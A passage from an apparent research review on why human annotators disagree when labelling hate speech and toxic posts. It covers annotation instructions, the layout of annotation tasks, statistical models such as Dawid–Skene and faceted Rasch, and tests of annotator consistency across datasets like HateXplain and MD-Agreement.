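| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group received a definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. These annotators answered the same question as the prescriptive group, about criteria rather than feelings, but agreed no better than the people who gave their personal opinions. The prescriptive group's higher agreement therefore came from the detailed guidelines, not from the wording of the question.

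The control and descriptive groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, many datasets that define hate speech in a sentence or two contain labels that are close to personal opinion, even though their creators asked annotators to apply a standard.

The kappas are a poor measure of how much people disagree over ordinary tweets. Röttger and colleagues took all 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, choosing only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. Half had a hateful majority and half did not. The researchers also put ten men and ten women in each group because they assumed this would produce more disagreement. The gap between the groups is still striking, since all of them labelled the same difficult tweets. It does not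 show that the guidelines gave the right answers or changed anyone's opinion, because annotators could follow the guidelines without agreeing with them.

### What a split vote means

Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a post hateful. If they gave their own opinions, they may really disagree, and a model should be uncertain too.

If annotators applied detailed guidelines and still split 60/40, the split points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. If an annotator made a mistake, a model may be right to be confident. If the guidelines have a gap, the model has good reason to be uncertain, but the remedy is to rewrite the guidelines. The soft label is (0.6, 0.4) in every case, so which ability is tested by comparing a model with it depends on the instructions annotators received.

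Some instructions mix the two approaches. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) built MD-Agreement, a dataset of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 American election and Black Lives Matter, specifically to study disagreement. They asked annotators, "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?", which sounds like a request for an opinion. They then told annotators to set their opinions aside and judge only the abusive content, and briefly defined offensive language as rude, violent or vulgar words meant to insult a targeted person or group.

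MD-Agreement's annotators split three to two on the tweet "Amen! Enough of this crap!" It is vulgar but insults nobody in particular. Under a strict reading of the definition, it isn't offensive, and annotators who labelled it offensive made a mistake. But as an answer to the opening question, "offensive" is a valid report of how someone felt. Given how Röttger and colleagues' control group behaved, it seems safer to treat MD-Agreement's votes as mostly personal judgements.

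### Recording which rule applied

When annotators disagree under prescriptive annotation, researchers normally have to guess whether the guidelines had a gap or an annotator made a mistake, because annotators record a label but not the rule behind it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording the rule instead. Annotators see a numbered list of guidelines with no mention of the final labels, and mark the ones that apply to each text. The researchers then convert each guideline into a label using a table the annotators never see.

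For hate speech, one guideline might describe derogatory generalisations about a group and another might describe threats. An annotator would match "Women are evil" to the first, and the researchers would convert that match to the label "hateful". If two annotators' labels differ, the researchers can see which guidelines they chose and find out whether the guidelines overlap or someone misread one. They can also relabel the whole dataset under a different scheme by changing the table that converts guidelines to labels, without having anyone reread the posts.

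Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method with four people and 200 sentences. The task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, not to find hate speech. One pair assigned labels in the usual way, and the other chose among 12 guidelines. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is read much like kappa. In the two batches of 100 sentences, the usual method gave an alpha of 0.54 and 0.62 on the labels, and the new method gave 0.46 and 0.58. With only one pair per method, this difference could easily be due to the people involved.

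Agreement on the guidelines themselves was only 0.29 and 0.39, and in most of these disagreements the two annotators still ended up with the same label. Annotators can therefore agree on a label for different reasons, even when they have the same guidelines. The extra information takes longer to collect, since the second pair took about 150 minutes per batch and the first about 60. The pair who assigned labels said they relied less on the guidelines as the work went on and consulted them mainly for hard cases.

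### The choice of answers

A yes-or-no question forces annotators with a mild reaction to choose yes or no. Two annotators who both find a post slightly rude may then give opposite answers, and the dataset will record a disagreement even though they barely disagree. Adding a third answer can help, but annotators can also disagree about when it applies.

Three annotators labelled each post in *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46. On 919 of the 20,148 posts, the three annotators chose three different labels. These posts have no majority label, so Mathew and colleagues left them out of their analysis, although they are among the most contested in the dataset.

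*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check on HateXplain's labels. A classifier disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers with experience in hate speech detection judged 335 of those labels problematic. They found several patterns, including an inconsistent boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech". They reviewed only posts where the classifier and the label differed, so the 335 cases don't give an error rate for the dataset.

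Annotators can also pick only one of the three answers. Someone who thinks a post is both hateful and offensive has to choose, and two people who agree completely about the post may choose differently. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, relabelled some of Davidson and colleagues' tweets and dropped this restriction because they thought it made the task too difficult.

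A graded scale lets annotators show how strongly they feel. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses several graded datasets, including a large one by Kumar and colleagues from 2021 with five levels from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". More levels give annotators more ways to differ, so unanimous votes should be rarer on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, even if each annotator's views are the same in both cases.

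Entropy is a poor summary of graded votes because it ignores the distance between answers. On a scale where 0 is "not offensive", 1 is "maybe" and 2 is "offensive", consider the ratings 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and the ratings 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Both have an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the first group disagrees far more. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore use the variance, which is 1.2 for the first set and 0.3 for the second. They also propose an "opposition index" for finding posts with two opposed camps:

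Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, middle and high end of the scale. The index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.8 for the first set of ratings, where two people chose the bottom of the scale and three chose the top, and 0 for the second, where nobody chose the bottom. A moderation team would probably want to treat these two posts differently, but a yes-or-no question could easily have produced the same 3–2 vote for both.

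### The order and layout of the questions

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of the task changes the labels when the definitions stay the same. They took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, deliberately including both agreed and disputed ones, and randomly assigned each of 917 American annotators to one of five layouts. All the annotators read the same tutorial with definitions and examples. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, so every tweet received 15 labels.

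| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

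Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech before answering the other question used the hate speech label a quarter more often than those who saw both questions on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of either kind. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Fatigue may also have affected the layouts that showed each tweet again in a second round, but Kern and colleagues did not test this.

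The majority labels changed too. Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels from any two layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Layout doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because different people labelled the tweets in each layout. No two groups used the same layout, so we can't tell how much two groups would have differed with the same layout. The differences in the overall shares are better evidence of layout's effect because they are based on about 9,000 labels per layout.

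Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels. The layout affected the classifiers less than it had affected the votes. Those trained on single-screen labels were slightly worse at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on other tweets) of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for classifiers trained on the other labels. Classifiers did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels.

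The average share of votes for "hate speech" on these tweets could be 27% or 34% depending on the screen layout, which limits how precisely the soft labels can test a model's uncertainty. If a model's probabilities differ from the soft labels by a few points, a different layout might have shifted the labels at least as much.

### How posts get into the dataset

Most online posts are harmless and uncontroversial, so a random sample contains few useful test cases. Dataset creators therefore look for difficult or hateful posts, and how they select them partly determines how much annotators disagree.

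To find contested tweets, Leonardelli and colleagues trained five slightly different classifiers on an older dataset and ran them on 400,000 tweets. The classifiers were unanimous on about 92% of these, split 4–1 on 5% and split 3–2 on 3%. The researchers then picked equal numbers from the three groups and had five people label each tweet. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, report that the annotators were unanimous on 4,535 tweets, split 4–1 on 3,156 and split 3–2 on 3,062.

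About 28% of the tweets in MD-Agreement therefore have the closest possible vote. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that about 12% of all 400,000 tweets would have had one. The estimate is rough because it relies on how the classifiers voted, but it is close to the 10% they found when five people relabeled 1,173 tweets from the test set of a popular competition. A model that does poorly on contested tweets will score worse on MD-Agreement than on a typical stream of tweets about the same subjects.

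Agreement among the classifiers used to select tweets for MD-Agreement correlated only moderately with agreement among the annotators (0.51), so the dataset contains many tweets on which the classifiers disagreed but people agreed. These tweets help identify models that are uncertain for the wrong reasons. But they also mean that the relationship between model uncertainty and human disagreement in MD-Agreement may not hold for ordinary tweets, especially for classifiers similar to those used in the selection.

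Mathew and colleagues found HateXplain's posts by searching Twitter and Gab, a social network, for words from lists used in earlier research. They excluded posts with links, pictures or videos because annotators might not have been able to see what the author was referring to. Excluding them presumably removed some disagreement caused by missing context, but moderators regularly have to deal with posts like these.

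### Screening, training and protecting annotators

Crowdworkers earn more if they work faster, so some of them click without reading. Most dataset creators try to exclude these people, but a strict check can also exclude people who read carefully and disagree.

Mathew and colleagues gave 621 people a trial set of 20 posts and kept the 253 who could classify them accurately. This screening makes sense if the posts have correct labels. But if the trial included a reclaimed slur or a dubious joke, it may have removed people for holding a minority view, and the remaining annotators would then agree more often than the public would.

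Leonardelli and colleagues screened annotators more carefully. In every group of five tweets, they included one check tweet that three expert linguists had labelled unanimously. If a worker got it wrong, they discarded that worker's labels for the whole group, and they removed everyone who scored below 70% on the check tweets overall. Because the experts had agreed on these tweets, a careful annotator with unusual opinions should usually have passed. Lu and colleagues describe MD-Agreement's annotators as trained, but the original paper describes only this screening and a page of instructions.

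In proper training, annotators practise, discuss their disagreements and learn to apply the rules in the same way, as the research assistants who labelled Latent Hatred did. Such training suits prescriptive annotation, where long guidelines are of little use to people who don't know them well. It would defeat the purpose of descriptive annotation, because annotators would learn to give the researchers' opinions instead of their own.

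Reading abuse for hours can also harm annotators, and the precautions against this affect the data. Röttger and colleagues warned annotators about the content before they started and let them withdraw at any time. Mathew and colleagues also warned annotators beforehand. Leonardelli and colleagues set no minimum amount of work, and found that people typically stopped after about 20 minutes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how annotators' identities affect their labels, used Perspective API to control how many toxic comments people would see. A dataset's share of toxic posts can therefore partly reflect what its creators thought was safe to show people. Short sessions also yield few labels per person, which makes it harder to tell whether someone is unusually strict.

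### Measuring Hate Speech and the Rasch model

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus adjusts statistically for strict and lenient annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They asked a series of narrow questions about each comment, rather than only whether it was hateful, and combined the answers into a continuous score. The score is meant to range from supportive messages to calls for genocide.

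*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists ten questions, covering sentiment, disrespect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech. Most have graded answers. Separate questions can show that people who disagree about whether a comment is "hate speech" still agree that it is insulting and doesn't call for violence. The survey page also underlined known slurs and explained that they might be slurs, to reduce disagreements caused by not knowing a word.

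Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a faceted Rasch model. Rasch models come from the theory of testing, where they separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of an exam question. The faceted version adds a term for the strictness of the examiner. Here the comment takes the place of the student and the annotator takes the place of the examiner:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

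On the left is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks answer k rather than the next less hateful answer, k − 1. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment, which is the score the researchers want
- δ, the difficulty of the question, which is high for genocide because few comments call for it
- α, the annotator's severity
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k

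The term "severity" may be confusing. Because the model subtracts α, a severe annotator needs more convincing before choosing a more hateful answer, like an examiner who rarely gives high marks.

If a yes-or-no question has a τ of 0 and a δ of 0.5, and the comment has a θ of 1, then the log odds of "yes" are 0.5 for an average annotator (α = 0), which is a probability of 62%. For an annotator with an α of 1, the log odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38%. For one with an α of −1, the probability is 82%. Disagreement among these annotators about the same question and comment is therefore expected under the model. Two "no" answers from severe annotators lower the comment's score less than two from lenient annotators.

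This only works if the researchers can tell severe annotators apart from mild comments, since either can produce low ratings. Kennedy and colleagues solved this by making the annotators' work overlap. Each person labelled 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that many people labelled, and the other 20 came in groups of four, with each group going to four different people. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), a longer account of the project, explains that this linked all the annotators in a single network, so the model could compare people who had no comments in common.

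Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the scores, which they consider enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, rather than the eight they started with. They also argue that annotators don't need to agree with one another, as long as each one interprets the questions consistently. They expect differences between people, as in a survey, but then subtract them to get one score, so their view is neither descriptive nor prescriptive.

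The subtraction is useful for studying disagreement. The model can account for annotators who differ only because some are severe and others lenient. When annotators of similar severity still disagree, the comment itself is probably open to different readings. But the model gives each person only one severity, so it doesn't fit someone who is quick to see hatred of one religion and slow to see hatred of another. Such a person could look just inconsistent. Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit, among other signs, to remove annotators who seemed to give poor-quality labels, so they may have removed some people like this.

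The score alone doesn't show whether a comment is contested either. According to UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, scores above 0.5 are roughly hate speech, scores below −1 are supportive or counter hate speech, and those in between are "neutral or ambiguous". A comment that everyone finds bland and one that readers disagree about could both score 0. Testing a model's uncertainty therefore requires the individual answers, which the public version includes.

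### Datasets that publish the votes

Civil Comments is by far the largest dataset with usable votes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a collection of nearly two million comments from a commenting platform of the same name, which closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten annotators rated each comment, though more than 100 rated some. The published toxicity score is the share of annotators who found the comment toxic, so it is already a soft label.

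The table lists datasets that publish individual votes or vote shares. The last column describes the instructions and includes Röttger and colleagues' rating where they gave one.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels per post | Scale | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | News comments | Nearly 2 million | About 10, sometimes over 100 | Share who found it toxic | Short definition |
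| Kumar and colleagues | Social media | About 107,600 | Mostly 5 | Five levels of toxicity | Descriptive |
| Measuring Hate Speech (public version) | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | 39,565 | 3.4 on average | Ten questions, mostly graded | Narrow questions, adjusted for severity |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | About 25,000 | 3 or more | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Neither type |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | 20,148 | 3 | Hate speech, offensive, normal | Definitions and examples, closer to prescriptive |
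| MD-Agreement | Twitter | 10,753 | 5 | Offensive or not | Mixed |
| Kern and colleagues | Twitter | 3,000 | 15, in five layouts | Hate speech or not; offensive or not | Definitions and examples |
| Röttger and colleagues | Twitter | 200 | 60, in three groups | Hateful or not | Descriptive, prescriptive and control |

MD-Agreement is convenient for testing models because it has five votes on every tweet and many close splits. But Leonardelli and colleagues left out the annotators' identifiers to prevent profiling, so researchers can see that the votes on a tweet split 3–2 but not whether the two dissenters also disagreed with everyone else on other tweets. Measuring Hate Speech identifies its annotators by number and includes an estimate of each one's severity, but it has fewer votes on most comments.

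## Annotation error, small samples and genuine difference of opinion

Individual votes show that annotators disagreed about a post, but not why. The cause matters because disagreement that came from careless clicking is no reason for a model to be uncertain about the post.

### Five sources of a split vote

The example tweets below come from *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a study of the causes of disagreement in MD-Agreement.

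| Source | What happens | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator misreads the post or clicks the wrong answer | A vote of "offensive" for "In a singular voice, art across the world.." | The annotator gives a different answer later, or gets obvious posts wrong |
| Chance in drawing annotators | The few people who saw the post divide differently from the wider population | Any post | A larger panel divides differently |
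| Missing context | The post leaves out something readers need | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" | Annotators say they are unsure, and agree once they see the whole thread |
| Ambiguous wording | Readers can take the words in two ways | A tweet repeating a taunt from a headline, which could pass for the author's own words | Annotators paraphrase the post differently |
| Different thresholds | Annotators understand the post in the same way but draw the line in different places | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" | Annotators point to the same words, answer confidently and stand by their answers |

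Unlike the other sources of disagreement, chance explains only which people the researchers asked, not how each of them voted. Annotators' thresholds for toxicity can differ because of who they are and what they believe.

Sandri and colleagues had a trained linguist label the causes of disagreement for 2,574 tweets on which the five annotators had split 4–1 or 3–2. The linguist judged the most likely cause to be subjectivity, which covers swearing, threats and divisive topics, for 66% of the tweets, ambiguity for 20% and missing information for 14%. "Sloppy annotation" was the most likely cause for only 12 tweets, or 0.5%. About 40% of the tweets were assigned more than one cause, most often subjectivity and missing information. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately well with the first (kappa = 0.59).

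The count of 12 tweets probably understates the number of careless votes. The linguist saw the tweets and the votes but couldn't question the annotators, and so could identify carelessness only where no sensible person could have voted that way. A random vote on a tweet about Trump, for example, would look like a political opinion. MD-Agreement's creators screened their annotators strictly, as Sandri and colleagues point out, so other datasets may contain many more mistakes.

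### How much chance there is in a few votes

Suppose 20% of the population would disagree with the majority about a post. If researchers draw three annotators at random, the probability that all three vote the same way is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, so the dataset would show no disagreement about such a post roughly half the time. With five annotators, the probability falls to 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or 33%.

HateXplain has three votes per post, and about 51% of its training posts are unanimous. The share would be roughly the same if a fifth of the population dissented on every post. HateXplain surely isn't like that, but it isn't safe to treat all its unanimous posts as uncontested.

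Small panels also make disagreement look milder than it is. A population split of 80/20 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but the recorded entropy would average about 0.55 bits with five annotators and 0.44 with three, because many panels include no dissenters.

The table shows how five randomly drawn annotators would vote on posts that divide the population to different degrees.

| Share of population who would say "offensive" | 5–0 for "offensive" | 4–1 | 3–2 | Majority says "not offensive" |
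|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 8% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 31% | 50% |

The population's split on a post is hard to infer from a vote. If half the posts in a dataset split the population 80/20 and the other half split it 60/40, about 31% of the 3–2 votes (in either direction) would come from the 80/20 posts.

Small panels also limit how well any model can score. In the 60% row, a panel of five returns the population's majority label only 68% of the time, so a model that always predicted that label would score 68% on such posts. On the posts where the panel split 3–2, it would score 60%. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models made more errors on comments that divided annotators, and some of those extra errors would appear even if the models always predicted the population's majority. Adding annotators helps slowly, since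 a panel of 11 returns the right majority on a 60/40 post about 75% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85%.

Soft labels have the same problem. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n the number of annotators. For a true share of 0.6, it gives 0.22 with five annotators and 0.07 with fifty. With five annotators, such a post will often get a soft label of 0.4 or 0.8, so a test that penalises a model for predicting 0.6 in these cases partly measures chance variation in the votes.

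How many annotators are enough depends on what the researchers want to measure. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset with 100 votes per item, though the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, not to detect toxicity. Kohli trained models on soft labels made from random subsets of the votes, then compared their predictions with all 100. With about 10 votes per item, the models' predicted vote shares were nearly as close to the human shares as they ever became. But the models needed 20 to 50 votes per item to get as good as they could at ranking items by how much people disagreed. How close the predicted shares are depends mostly on the size of the majority, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes, while the ranking also depends on the smaller shares.

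Kohli expects the exact numbers to vary between tasks, but found a similar pattern in an exploratory test on content safety. The relaxed test, which requires only lower confidence on contested posts, may need more votes per post than matching the soft labels, even though it looks less demanding. That would make it difficult to use in toxicity research, where most datasets have five or fewer votes per post.

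All these calculations assume that researchers draw annotators at random from the population they care about. Crowdworkers are not a random sample of that population, and adding more of them reduces random error but not selection bias.

### The argument that disagreement is noise

Aggregating votes makes sense if each post has one true label, and annotators make mistakes independently and are right more often than wrong. Their mistakes then tend to cancel out. If every annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

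Five annotators will vote 4–1 for the likelier label 41% of the time, whether each has a 20% chance of making a mistake or 20% of the population they are drawn from holds a different opinion. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the votes on a single post, so they have to look for patterns across many posts or ask annotators for more than a vote.

The Dawid–Skene model looks for patterns across posts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed it for patient records, where several doctors may take down different histories and nobody knows the true one. It estimates how common each true label is and how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular label is true. It then combines these with Bayes' rule:

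P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × θ₃ₖ × …

Here πₖ is the share of posts whose true label is k, and θⱼₖ is the probability that annotator j would vote as they did if the true label were k.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's label differs from the majority's. The example has two abstract categories, which could stand for "offensive" and "not offensive", with 20% of posts truly offensive.

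| Annotator | Says "offensive" when the post is offensive | Says "offensive" when it isn't | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Offensive |
| B | 65% | 30% | Offensive |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not offensive |

If the post is offensive, C has made a rare mistake, and the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it isn't, A and B have raised false alarms, as they often do, and the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 that the post is offensive, although two of the three annotators said it was. The rarity of offensive posts only partly explains this result, since the probability would still be 0.34 if half of all posts were offensive.

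In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority labels, and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise. Dawid and Skene describe this procedure, called expectation maximisation, as "slow but sure".

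Passonneau and Carpenter show that a spammer who answers "offensive" 90% of the time, whatever the post, has no effect on the model's result. A biased but attentive annotator still contributes. If they call nearly everything offensive, their rare "not offensive" votes are strong evidence.

Dawid–Skene also works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators, so the true labels were known. With three votes per item from a pool of five experts and seven mediocre annotators, it recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. The difference grew to between 9 and 11 percentage points in another simulation, where annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to real crowdworkers who chose the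 dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 votes per sentence. For most sentences, the model gave one sense a very high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Low agreement across a dataset therefore doesn't show that its questions have no right answers.

### Do its premises hold for toxicity?

The assumption that every post has one true label is the hardest to defend. Plank accepts it for questions like whether an image contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model can't test this assumption, because the model is built on it. Suppose 25 annotators, each assumed to be 80% accurate, vote 15–10 that a post is offensive, and the two labels are equally common. Under the model, each "offensive" vote multiplies the odds that the post is offensive by 4, and each opposing vote divides them by 4. The 15–10 vote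 therefore gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. A 3–2 vote, also a 60% majority, would give a probability of only 80%.

If 40% of readers really do disagree, the model has turned a stable division of opinion into near certainty. Fitted to a dataset full of 60/40 posts, it would estimate lower accuracies and give less extreme probabilities, but it would still become more certain with more votes. The 99.9% is the probability that "offensive" is the one true label, which is a different quantity from the soft label of 0.6, the share of people who chose it.

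*AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining ratings from language models, shows that the Dawid–Skene model is the wrong kind of model when the quality being judged varies by degree, even if annotators agree on what that quality is, because the model sorts items into classes. With enough data, its estimates settle on the class model that best fits the ratings, which is still not the true model. This would apply to offensiveness if it is a matter of degree, as Kennedy and colleagues assumed when they measured hatefulness on a continuous scale.

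Independence is also doubtful. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), it requires that each person's mistakes be unrelated to everyone else's and that the text affect the votes only through its true label. Two hateful posts would therefore have to be equally easy to recognise. The paper says that violations mostly stem from vague coding rules, which are common in toxicity datasets.

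Adding votes can make the majority label less accurate for implicit hate, because most annotators tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of annotators miss a coded phrase because they don't know the code. A majority of five would then recognise the post as hateful only 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a similar problem in a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names and so agreed with one another more than their accuracy justified.

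Finally, researchers have to assume that annotators are mostly right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that if one swaps the two true labels and adjusts every annotator's error rates to match, the model predicts the same votes. Researchers therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether a pool of annotators is reliable or consistently wrong, and need an outside assumption, for instance that one particular annotator is informative. Such an assumption is harmless for product names, but for slurs and political jokes it means deciding whose judgement counts as correct.

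### The argument that disagreement is information

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an influential case for keeping annotator disagreement. Sandri and colleagues cite them for the view that disagreement can help researchers understand the task, the data and the annotators. Plank places them among researchers who think a text can have a range of reasonable interpretations.

Plank's idea of human label variation assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement. Plank cites a 2019 study of textual inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. On this view, a single label misrepresents such items in the dataset, in training and in evaluation. Plank notes that removing the disputed items wastes data and can produce worse models.

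A split among annotators is informative about a post only if another panel of similar people would divide in about the same way. For the split to reflect settled opinions, individuals should also mostly vote the same way if asked again. And if something in the text causes the split, the text should help predict it. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from informative variation is an open problem, and that researchers still lack a good theory of what distinguishes an error from a hard case.

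Both arguments could be right, but about different votes in the same dataset. Researchers have tried several ways to tell which argument applies to which votes.

### Asking the same people again

An annotator with a firm view of a post should give it the same label when they see it again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Consistency is Key* by having sixteen American crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The items were 50 tweets from MD-Agreement, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them, and 50 items from each of three other datasets.

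When annotators labeled the same tweet twice, they gave the same answer in 74.4% of cases, while two different annotators agreed in 68.3%. Annotators therefore disagreed with their own earlier answers about four-fifths as often as they disagreed with each other (26% versus 32%). Much of the apparent disagreement between people on these tweets could come from individual annotators answering inconsistently.

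This is the strongest evidence that not every split is between people with settled opinions, though it doesn't show that annotators were careless. Someone who finds a tweet borderline may give different honest answers on different days, in which case the post really is uncertain. The experiment was small, and people would presumably be more consistent on clear posts. But an earlier hate speech study by Abercrombie and others found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

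Changes in an annotator's own answers also limit the accuracy of models that predict each annotator's votes separately. If people repeat their answers only 74.4% of the time, even a perfect model of each person's tendencies could predict at most about 85% of their votes on these tweets.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual posts:

| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
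|---|---|---|
| Individuals repeat their answers | Difference of opinion (18% of the tweets) | Straightforward (38%) |
| Individuals change their answers | Ambiguity, difficulty or poor work (30%) | Shared errors or changing values (14%) |

Only 18% of the tweets fell in the table's cell for difference of opinion, whereas Sandri and colleagues' linguist attributed 66% of disputed tweets from the same dataset to subjectivity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the shares in the table depend on the threshold between high and low agreement. But the gap shows how much the apparent cause of disagreement depends on the method.

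The diagnosis also failed when two researchers checked it. They read the items and judged whether each was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements had no significant relationship to the cells. They also agreed poorly with each other on the tweets, with a kappa of 0.26. Either the table doesn't separate opinion from ambiguity, or experts can't reliably do so by reading a post. The second explanation would also cast doubt on the linguist's figures.

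### Checking annotators against themselves

Few datasets include repeat labels, but researchers can still check whether a person's votes on different posts are consistent. Unlike checks that compare annotators with one another, this check doesn't penalise people for holding a minority view.

Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, automated the check with a small language model, Mistral 7B. They gave it ten of an annotator's labelled comments as examples and asked it to predict that person's other labels. If it predicted poorly, they treated the annotator as inconsistent and removed that person from the dataset. They tested this on 20,000 comments from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset and on VOICED, a set of 2,338 YouTube comments. At their preferred cut-off, they removed about 30% of the annotators in the first dataset and 45% in the second.

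Dutta and colleagues then used the same language model to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents found offensive. The predictions were more accurate after their own filtering than after filtering with CrowdTruth, a method associated with Aroyo and Welty that rates annotators by how much they agree with others. For example, the score for Democrats in VOICED rose from 0.45 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested how well the model predicted votes after keeping the people whose votes it could predict.

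Some of the annotators that Dutta and colleagues removed do seem careless. One labelled "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive and let a lewd comment pass. Others may have had opinions that the model did not capture. One annotator saw two comments saying that the government should not control abortion, and labelled as offensive the one whose author also disapproved of abortion and of "rioting", but not the one that called supporters of a ban "crazies". Dutta and colleagues present this as an inconsistency, but a firm supporter of abortion rights might well give those two labels.

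The choice of language model had little effect on the lists of inconsistent annotators. When two models each picked out the less consistent half of the annotators, the people on both lists made up at least 60% of everyone on either list. For two random halves, that share would be 33%. But language models may make the same mistakes, for instance about dialect. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot robustly distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and that it is less reliable for people who labelled few posts. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, annotators typically labelled 20 comments each, which leaves ten for the test.

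### Comparing the words annotators highlight

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, so researchers can check whether people who disagreed were reacting to the same thing. Muhumuza and colleagues checked this for posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If each highlights four words and three are the same, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

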